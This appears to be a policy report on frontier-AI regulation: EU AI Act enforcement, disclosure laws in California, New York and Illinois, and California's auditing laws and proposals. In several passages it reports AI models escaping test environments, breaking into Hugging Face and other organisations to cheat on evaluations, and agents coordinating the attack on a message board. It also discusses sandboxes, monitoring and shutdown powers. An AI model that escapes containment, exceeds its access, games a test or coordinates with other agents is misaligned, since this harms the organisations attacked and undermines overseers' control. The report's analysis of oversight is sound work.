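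By then the AI Office had a harder case, because OpenAI had disclosed in July that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the models did this to cheat on their evaluation. Anthropic said that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament as a member, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, according to 高. Euractiv has also reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. Both reports could be true, since the Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

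According to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Among other things, it asked whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of. On 9 October, Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Virkkunen was urging companies to release their newest models only after successful safety tests. The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, how the companies had changed their practices, and whether new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

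Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the legal question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers have argued that this exemption covers the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

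The Code's text helps the Commission somewhat. Its signatories promise to manage risk throughout a model's life, expressly including development before release, and to keep models in sandboxes. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act, and a fine for breaching Article 55 must be based on the Act. The Commission's position may therefore depend largely on whether the models involved were already on sale. One of OpenAI's two models was Sol, which Stan calls a flagship. The research exemption would be a weaker defence for a model that customers were already using.

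### Self-declaration and the power to check

In November, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to EU leaders. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell supported it. According to Uuk's summary, the organisations object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about training compute and test results, and to use all its powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

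Under the Code, a provider counts its own training compute, sets its own risk tiers, chooses the tests and the external evaluators, and then decides whether the risk is acceptable. The regulator can check these declarations by requesting more samples, obtaining the model and running its own tests, so a company that overstates its safety has to reckon with that possibility. Tax authorities also rely on self-declaration, which works tolerably well where people expect some audits.

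There is little sign of audits so far. The Commission told Bloomberg in December that it had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies. In July, Stan put the evaluation unit's staff at 36. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended a staff of 100 for the AI Office's safety unit and much higher pay for technical specialists.

The Office is trying to extend its oversight with outside help. In July it showed experts from 19 organisations a draft system for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports positive feedback and some concerns, and describes the Office's views as provisional. The Commission's *Call for participants* seeks advice on "embedded evaluations", which presumably means evaluators working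 inside a company. The Office has also opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for firms that build on other companies' models, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Whistleblowers may be the most useful of these sources for a small regulator, because a company's own staff know which test results it left out.

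### What public benchmarks can add

Once a model is on the market, anyone with access can run public benchmarks on it and compare the results with the company's account. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, tried to organise such evidence around the Code. They linked each benchmark to particular harms, and those harms to the Code's four listed risks. Their index draws 1,188 test items from 19 benchmarks and covers 18 models.

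Published questions may have leaked into training data, so the index leaves the originals out of its scores. It uses four altered versions of each item, with changes to features such as wording or framing, and a longer scenario in which the model acts as an agent under pressure to complete a task. When the researchers counted only a model's worst response to each item, scores were 14 to 37 points lower than the average.

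That drop doesn't necessarily show that models are sensitive to wording. A model that randomly responds safely 90% of the time, regardless of wording, would give five safe responses to an item only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so its score would fall by 31 points. A human check of a sample also found that 17% of the altered items no longer tested the original harm. But for misuse, the worst response is arguably the right one to count, since a person who wants dangerous help can ask again.

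A larger problem for judging compliance is that the index mainly measures how safely a model behaves, whereas the Code's tiers depend on what the model can do. On CBRN risk, where a higher score means safer, Anthropic's models score 85.7 out of 100 and those of the French company Mistral score 9.4. Mistral's models may score lower because they refuse less often, so the gap doesn't show that they know more about weapons.

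The dashboard lets users account for capability by combining the safety score with a general measure of intelligence. At equal weight, the combined score is the square root of safety × (100 − capability). A model with 85 for safety and 65 for capability gets about 55, while one with 50 and 30 gets about 59, so the model with the lower safety score ranks higher. Whether that ranking is right depends on how well the more capable model's safeguards hold, which the formula doesn't measure. General intelligence is also only a rough proxy for knowledge of weapons.

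Emmerson and colleagues state that their scores measure neither total systemic risk nor legal compliance, and that experts could reasonably map the benchmarks differently. The benchmarks cover the four risks unevenly. Emmerson and colleagues also cite *Bench-2-CoP*, a 2025 study by Prandi and colleagues that mapped existing benchmark questions to the Code and found substantial gaps. Of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 agreed that they understood what a score meant, but only 10 agreed that they understood what it did not represent. Public benchmarks can give the AI Office a reason to ask questions, for example when a model readily answers requests that its provider reported as blocked, but they can't replace tests on the version with the fewest safeguards, which outsiders rarely have.

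### A protein model outside the category

None of these duties apply to a model that isn't general-purpose, even if it is dangerous. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) consider whether the general-purpose category covers ESM3, EvolutionaryScale's family of models for predicting and designing proteins. They argue that such models could make parts of biological weapons development easier and that providers should have to assess this risk. They conclude that the Act doesn't currently regulate ESM3 in a meaningful way.

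The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition leaves open whether many different tasks within biology are enough. One recital treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training as general, which supports including ESM3, whose smallest version has 1.4 billion. Annex XIII also mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. But another recital's typical examples are models that handle text, images, audio or video.

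The Commission's guidelines suggest that ESM3, which generates proteins, is not a general-purpose model. Their indicative test for a general-purpose model is training compute above 10^23 operations and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines also list models of weather or physical systems among those outside the rules. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, but Article 51 limits this power to general-purpose models, so it would not cover ESM3 if ESM3 is excluded from that category.

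Qureshi and colleagues write that even the smallest ESM3 passes the 10^23 mark, with 1.07 × 10^24 operations, but this looks like a mistake. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each unit of training data. The smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, so one pass through the 771 billion units they cite takes about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, roughly 1/165 of their figure. One pass takes about 4.5 × 10^23 for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, so their figure is probably for that version. If so, the smallest version, which anyone can download, fails the compute test as well as the language test, and redefining "language" wouldn't bring it under the rules.

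The guidelines aren't binding, however, and they call for a case-by-case assessment. Without amending the Act, the Commission could decide that broad ability within biology is general enough, although a provider could challenge that reading before the Court of Justice. The 2023 US order, since revoked, set a separate, lower threshold for biological models, so the question didn't arise there.

How much the gap matters depends on how dangerous biological AI models are, which researchers dispute. Qureshi and colleagues cite work by Peppin and others that finds current biological tools unlikely to increase real-world risk, but they also cite researchers who expect AI to help attackers considerably. They base their own assessment of ESM3 on what they call subjective judgement, not on experiments. If they are right about the danger, the usual remedy would be to restrict who can use the model. EvolutionaryScale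 already offers the two larger versions only through its own servers, with safety filtering, but restricting the smallest version would not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

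## Disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to publish a summary of their safety evidence. Under the EU Code, developers give most of this evidence to a regulator in confidence. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since adopted laws that repeat most of its wording. All three laws allow a developer to release a model it knows to be dangerous, as long as the developer tells the truth about the model and keeps its own promises.

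### Who the California law covers

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the statute, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning. The protein model ESM3 falls far short of the threshold. The law also doesn't cover a small firm that prompts another company's model to rank CVs, because a frontier developer must itself have used that much computing power or intend to.

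Most of the safety duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those whose revenues, including their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with few customers could therefore train a model as capable as any on the market and publish little more than its contact details, the release date and the intended uses. It would still have to report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so it's unclear what would happen if it didn't comply. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions.

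### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, so a series of smaller attacks doesn't count even if their combined harm exceeds these thresholds. The model must also have done one of a few things listed in the law, such as giving "expert-level assistance" to someone who makes or releases a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon.

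The statute doesn't define "expert-level". The term most naturally means help as good as a human specialist could give, regardless of who receives it. On that reading, a model that gives novices useful but mediocre help might fall outside the definition. Under the EU Code, its developer would still have to consider whether the model significantly lowers the barriers for attackers.

The definition also excludes information that anyone can find in substantially similar form somewhere other than a foundation model. An uplift study makes much the same comparison between a model's help and other sources. But a developer would be unwise to dismiss a study's result just because every fact is online, because advice that selects the relevant facts for one person and corrects that person's mistakes is arguably not in "substantially similar form" to journal articles.

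### What the developer must publish

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, the review of test results before release, its use of third parties, and the security of its model weights. The developer chooses the thresholds, and the law includes none of the EU Code's rules for setting them.

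SB 53 also requires testing only indirectly. A developer must describe in its framework how it assesses dangerous capabilities, and must then do what it has described. The law sets no standard for elicitation, evaluators' qualifications or testing time.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A system card can serve as the report. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. A developer that hired no such evaluators can report that.

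Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Some redaction is sensible in biology, where a detailed result could help an attacker. Developers must explain what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. They must keep the full version for five years but don't have to send it to the state.

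Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the dangers from models they use only internally, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential. An analysis by the California Legislature lists the change that exempted them from public disclosure among the late amendments to the bill.

### A truthful report of a dangerous result

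Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue finds in its own tests that a new model can give expert-level help with a biological weapon. The developer describes the result accurately in the system card and releases the model the same day.

If the card also covers the other required subjects, the developer has met its duty to publish. It has made no false statement, and it has no incident to report because nobody has been harmed yet. So whether it has broken the law depends on what it promised in its framework.

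| Promise in the framework | What the developer does | Likely result under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Executives will review the test results before release | They review the results and approve the release | No violation |
| Filters will block dangerous answers from the first day | It releases the model without filters and admits it | Breach of its own framework |
| Filters will block dangerous answers from the first day | It releases the model without filters and claims to have followed the framework | Breach of its own framework and a false statement |
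| Filters will block dangerous answers from the first day | Before release, it drops the promise and publishes the new framework with its reasons | Probably no violation |

The developer may even be able to drop the promise before disclosing that it has done so, because it has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework. Customers could be using the model before anyone outside the company knows the promise is gone. The statute doesn't settle which version binds the developer in the meantime. The attorney general could argue that the version on the website still applied on release day, or that leaving it up was misleading.

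Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations, so a developer that released the model without filters and lied about it might face $2 million if a court counted the breach and the lie separately. For this company, $1 million is 0.05% of a year's revenue, whereas the maximum fine under the EU AI Act would be 3%, or $60 million. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum of $10 million, according to the legislative analysis.

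The ban on false statements exempts those made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that tested carefully and missed a dangerous capability is therefore protected. One that barely tested and announced that it found nothing might not be protected, because its statement was arguably unreasonable even if sincere.

SB 53 also leaves other legal claims intact. If someone used the model in an attack, the victims could try to sue under ordinary liability law, and the system card would be evidence that the developer had known of the danger. The risk of such a lawsuit could deter a large company more than the fine, but it also gives developers a reason to test less or to describe the results vaguely.

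### New York's lost ban

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed an earlier version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that went beyond disclosure. It would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Under that version, the developer in the example might have had to hold its model back even if it had described the model honestly in its system card.

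Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, but only after legislators agreed to change it. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the original article with one modelled on California's law. The new article does not ban the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Hochul signed the amending bill on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

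Under the new text, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people. A company that files it and pays its share of the office's costs meets the condition, regardless of its model's capabilities.

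The department's power to make rules may matter more. It can consider further reporting and publication requirements, such as requiring developers to send it their frameworks. New York also requires the framework to describe "in detail" how a developer handles each subject, which gives the state firmer grounds than California has for rejecting a vague one. The rulemaking power would be hard to read as allowing a ban on releases, since legislators had just removed one from the bill. The final text also omits third-party audits and whistleblower protections, according to *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, a note from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

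### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law on 6 July 2026. It goes further than California's and New York's by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

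The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the auditor to have experience of working with specialists in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

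In the example, an auditor could discover that the developer had promised filters and released the model without them, even if the system card claimed otherwise. This is an improvement on California, where the attorney general would probably need a tip to find out. But the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and its own framework. If the framework promises only that executives will review the results, the developer can release the same model and get a clean report. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do with their financial auditors, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has some reason to be lenient.

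| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
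| Company disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Special whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |

Levi and colleagues call the result an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine sees a de facto national standard. The second description seems more accurate for now, because a developer that writes a detailed framework, reports incidents within 72 hours and hires an auditor will have met most of what all three states require.

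### Disclosure without a floor

John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A 2024 rule specifying which biology benchmark to run, for example, might be useless by now, whereas a developer can revise its framework within weeks.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) make a related argument. Legislators face what they call an evidence dilemma, because acting early may lock in policies that don't work and waiting may leave the public exposed. They argue that a disclosure law eases this dilemma by producing evidence for better rules later. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so in their view the state should trust them to design their own safety practices and have public bodies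 verify what they claim. Some of the report's contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the law. One writer now works at California's Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

So far California relies much more on trust than on verification. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves write that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. Whistleblower protection is at least fairly broad. SB 53's special protections cover only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, but Kodama and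 Chen explain that general California law also protects any other employee in the state who reports a violation.

Even with better verification, the three state laws would not set a minimum standard of safety. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". It contrasts the law with SB 1047, an earlier, vetoed California bill that would have prohibited some deployments and required audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation likewise objected in 2026 that none of the three laws requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. The group adds that over the past two years each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its own commitments.

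SB 53 may even make this worse. Companies can be penalized for breaking the promises in their frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise little. The developer in the example would have been safer from the attorney general if it had never mentioned filters. Public comparison gives companies a reason to promise more, since journalists, customers and rivals can see whose framework promises least. Developers that have signed the EU Code must also write stricter thresholds for the AI Office, and might find it awkward to publish weaker ones in California.

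CSIS sees signs of a consensus on requiring published frameworks, and OpenAI wants Congress to turn the three state laws into a national one. The consensus covers the need for a framework but not how good it has to be. Disclosure seems justified as a first step if legislators use what they learn to set minimum standards. If they don't, companies will still decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, although those decisions will be on record.

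### The first year of compliance

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation under the law. It alleged that OpenAI had violated its own framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that the model had reached OpenAI's "high" level of cybersecurity risk. According to the group, the framework requires special safeguards at that level against deception and sabotage by the model itself, and OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before release. OpenAI disputes this. Anyone can read the framework, but outsiders can do little to check which safeguards a company had in place on a given day. The group could make its allegation only because the framework named specific safeguards.

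SB 53 was less effective in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 AI agents found a message board where they could coordinate, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that similar escapes at Anthropic and Meta didn't trigger the law either.

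SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, which for a loss of control means death or bodily injury. The legislative analysis shows this was deliberate, because late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that had already hurt someone. The fourth category requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to provoke that behaviour. A lawyer could argue that the OpenAI models' escape was a deception of this kind and that the test was not designed to provoke it.

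Snow evidently read the category more narrowly, but the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, finds the answer "far from clear". It adds that all three states define a critical safety incident identically. New York's 72-hour deadline would therefore have made no difference if the attack wasn't reportable. The EU Code does better here because it makes a serious cybersecurity breach reportable even if nobody is hurt.

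There is some evidence that a framework worked as intended. Less than a month after disclosing the attack, OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. SB 53 may be only partly responsible, since the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, according to the law's preamble. OpenAI had once opposed the law but asked California in August to strengthen it.

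From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report every year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must report on the whistleblower reports. Both must anonymise and aggregate the information, so readers will learn roughly how many reports there were but not which company sent them. An escape like the one in July won't appear unless the company reports it voluntarily or California widens its definition of an incident.

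## California's plan for independent checking

An earlier version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check what they publish, but late amendments removed this requirement, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Legislators also cut audits from bills on companion chatbots and health care. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, found that California had not yet enacted any bill requiring independent audits of AI. The committee thought the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit, to what standards, and how to keep auditors independent and competent. Two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September begin to set those rules.

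### SB 813 and the verification organisations

Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency will designate auditors who specialise in AI risk as independent verification organisations (IVOs), according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Companies, universities and nonprofits can apply, and each applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess a model's risks, has enough technical staff and is independent of the companies it would assess. It must also write procedures for withdrawing a designation, for example after a misleading audit report or a lapse in cybersecurity.

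No developer has to use an IVO. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework", and the text states that an audit is not a condition of releasing a model. A developer might still pay for an audit to reassure customers or prepare for a lawsuit. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law counts as relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

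The law doesn't set a level of safety for models either. The version before the committee in July would have created a seven-member commission to write a minimum standard and an advanced one, and IVOs would have verified that a model's risk was appropriate. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to write standards for everything from health care to transport. TechNet, another trade association, warned that California's standards might conflict with those of other states, since Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing similar schemes. The enacted law has no commission, and the agency will instead consult working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. For now, two IVOs could assess the same model by different methods, reach opposite conclusions, and both comply with the law.

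### AB 1405 and the register of auditors

AB 1405 is stricter, at least for auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would presumably count, because the framework is binding. A biologist hired by a developer to probe a model for dangerous knowledge might not have to register, because that work tests the model rather than the company's controls.

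Like SB 813, the law doesn't require developers to commission audits. To register, an auditor pays a fee, lists its certifications, describes its services in up to 500 words and submits a standard operating procedure. There is no exam or minimum experience requirement, but the people on each audit must together have the skills for it, and the agency can adopt further professional standards. Anyone can report misconduct on the agency's website. The agency can refer auditors to the attorney general, and can remove them from the register after giving them a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

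The independence rules let an auditor charge a reasonable fee but bar other ties to the developer that would probably impair its judgement. An auditor can't audit its own earlier work or assign anyone who, as an employee of the developer in the previous 12 months, had a material role in the subject of the audit. Individuals can't negotiate for a job with the developer while they work on the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final law has no waiting period.

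An accounting firm that follows its profession's rules counts as meeting all these requirements, including the one on skills. Those rules require competence, but accountants are unlikely to have written them with biological weapons in mind.

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom shortened the agency's deadlines. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moves the deadline for the IVO criteria from January 2028 to 1 May 2027, and the deadline for the register from January 2029 to 1 December 2027. The order can't change the statutory date from which auditors must register, so California may have a register for 13 months before auditors have to join it. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor could revoke the order.

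### The November recommendations

The order cites apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products, and AI agents that hacked other companies. It asks the Government Operations Agency whether California should require large developers to have IVOs on site, get their safety reports independently verified and build a "kill switch" for frontier models.

The agency's recommendations go well beyond the two laws. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release the Governor of California issued on 18 November, summarises them. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require them to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would also need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The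 agency also wants a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

Newsom's order had raised the possibility of letting IVOs decide which standards were adequate. The agency prefers that the state decide, which would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient IVO. The July incident also supports testing before deployment, because a check on release day comes too late if a model escapes from a test inside the company. But these are only recommendations, and most need new legislation.

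### AB 1, a proposal

On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote AB 1405, introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. The bill would amend SB 53 and turn many of the recommendations into law. It is still a proposal, and legislators may change any part of it. Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) lists two advocacy groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, as co-sponsors. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is also a co-sponsor.

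Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes the main provisions. Developers would have to assess and address severe threats before using a model internally or releasing it. State-assigned evaluators would oversee large frontier developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release. The rules would cover more companies than SB 53 does, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026). One reason is a lower compute threshold, which Mowshowitz's commentary on the bill's text, *RTFB* (2026), puts at 10^25 operations, the figure in the EU's AI Act, instead of 10^26.

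Unlike SB 53, AB 1 would let an official stop the release of a model that its developer has truthfully reported as dangerous. This is an emergency power, so its usefulness will depend largely on whether the final wording treats a bad test result as an emergency before anyone has been hurt.

The bill has a reasonable chance of passing. The Assembly's speaker is a co-author, and Mowshowitz lists individual staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its supporters. He strongly endorses the bill himself but expects some technical fixes. Newsom's successor would decide whether to sign it.

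Congress could also override California's plan. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft released in June, would block state laws on model development for three years and require large developers to retain a federally licensed IVO. Its sponsors introduced a revised bill in July. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the revised bill includes independent third-party assurance but would still displace state safeguards.

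### Three things called an audit

An auditor might check that a company followed its own framework, repeat the company's tests, or judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Much of the debate about these laws treats all three as one activity, called an "audit".

Suppose a developer claims that its new model doesn't substantially help novices develop a biological weapon. In its framework, the developer promised a trial with novices and a review by executives before release. In the trial, 10 of 50 novices who had only internet search completed a harmless stand-in task, compared with 13 of 50 who also had the model. The executives reviewed the result, noted that the difference wasn't statistically significant and approved the release. The times in the table are rough estimates.

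| Kind of audit | Access | Expertise | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer follow its framework? | The framework, the trial plan, dated results and minutes of the review | Auditing, and enough science to read a trial plan | Weeks |
| Does the test give the same result again? | The model with the fewest safeguards, the trial materials and the raw data | Biologists, statisticians and people skilled in elicitation | Days to reanalyse the data, months for a new trial |
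| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | All of the above, plus tests of safeguards, records of attempted misuse and perhaps classified intelligence | Biosecurity and knowledge of likely attackers, plus authority to decide how much risk the public should bear | Weeks once the evidence exists, and again after major changes |

The developer passes the first audit easily because it ran the trial it promised and the executives met. The auditor never has to use the model. Illinois's annual audit will mainly be of this kind, and so are the covered audits for which AB 1405 requires registration.

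Repeating the trial would be hard because an auditor would need many more participants. The success rate rose from 20% to 26%, a gain of 6 percentage points, but with so few people the 95% interval runs from about −10 to +22 points. A second trial of the same size could easily show a fall by chance. An auditor would need about 770 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 6 points, and few could recruit that many before a release. They could more realistically reanalyse the raw data and have other biologists grade the answers again. That would catch scoring mistakes, but it wouldn't reveal whether the participants had used the model badly.

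An auditor judging the risk has to ask whether this trial supports the claim. The trial can't rule out a gain of 22 points, which would more than double the success rate, so a finding of "no significant difference" doesn't establish "no substantial help". The auditor must also decide how well the harmless task represents the real one and whether the filters would stop a determined user.

A state standard would help most with this third kind of audit. It could, for example, require the upper end of the interval to stay below 10 points. The developer would then fail on the same evidence that let it pass the first audit. Choosing the 10-point limit is as much a political decision as a scientific one, which is a good reason not to leave it to a firm the developer has hired.

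Anthropic has proposed something close to the third kind. The framework it published in June, which the Assembly committee quotes at length, would give an independent evaluator access to the developer's unredacted risk report and most capable models. The evaluator would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's estimate of each risk.

### Who pays, who is qualified and who finds out

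Under both 2026 laws, a developer that wants an audit chooses and pays the auditor. SB 813 forbids fees that depend on the result, and AB 1405 forbids other compromising interests. Neither rule covers an auditor's hope of being hired again. A firm that depends on audits for its income has reason to fear removal from the register, but someone has to report the misconduct first, and a developer that received a flattering report won't report it.

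AB 1 would address this more directly, because evaluators assigned by the state wouldn't depend on the developer for the job. Anthropic's framework suggests government or pooled funding, which would also make evaluators less financially dependent on developers. Some evaluators want stricter rules for themselves. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators.

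The shortage of qualified people may be the harder problem. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They have an interest in saying so because their members would be audited, but they are probably close to the truth about biology. An assessor of the trial above needs to understand laboratory work, language models and statistics, and developers compete to hire people who understand all three. AB 1405's 12-month rule sensibly keeps recent employees from auditing their own projects, but it also excludes some of the best-informed candidates.

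A register helps developers find auditors but doesn't train new ones. Anthropic's framework calls for public money for new evaluators. If the state requires testing at every stage before there are enough assessors, developers will either wait for one or settle for superficial checks. Starting with compliance audits, as Illinois is doing, would avoid that wait but would leave the biological claim untested for longer.

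Secrecy limits what the public learns from these checks. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the developer but doesn't require anyone to publish it. IVOs must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, governance and funding, but not on what they found. Even for a biological test, an auditor could publish its conclusion, the size of the trial and the limits on its access without revealing dangerous information. AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees when they report that the auditor has broken the register's rules, but that clause doesn't cover an employee who wants to warn the authorities about the developer's model.

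Some critics think audits could make things worse by offering false comfort. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that evaluators can't certify much because experts agree on too little about advanced AI, including how to make it safe. It proposes putting the burden of proof on companies and stopping risky research until they meet it. One reader objected that evaluators' work was often instrumental in getting existing regulations passed and taken seriously.

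The reply is fair as history, but people may still read too much into a clean report. Cen (2026), in *CA bills on AI auditing*, slides for a reading group, notes that a law can't be enforced if nobody can test compliance with it, but that audits can also turn into box-ticking. AB 1405 partly addresses this by requiring auditors to list what they didn't assess and where they lacked access. In the biological example, a careful reader could see from that list that the auditor had checked the minutes but never tested the model. However, the developer could keep the list to itself and still announce that it had passed an independent audit.
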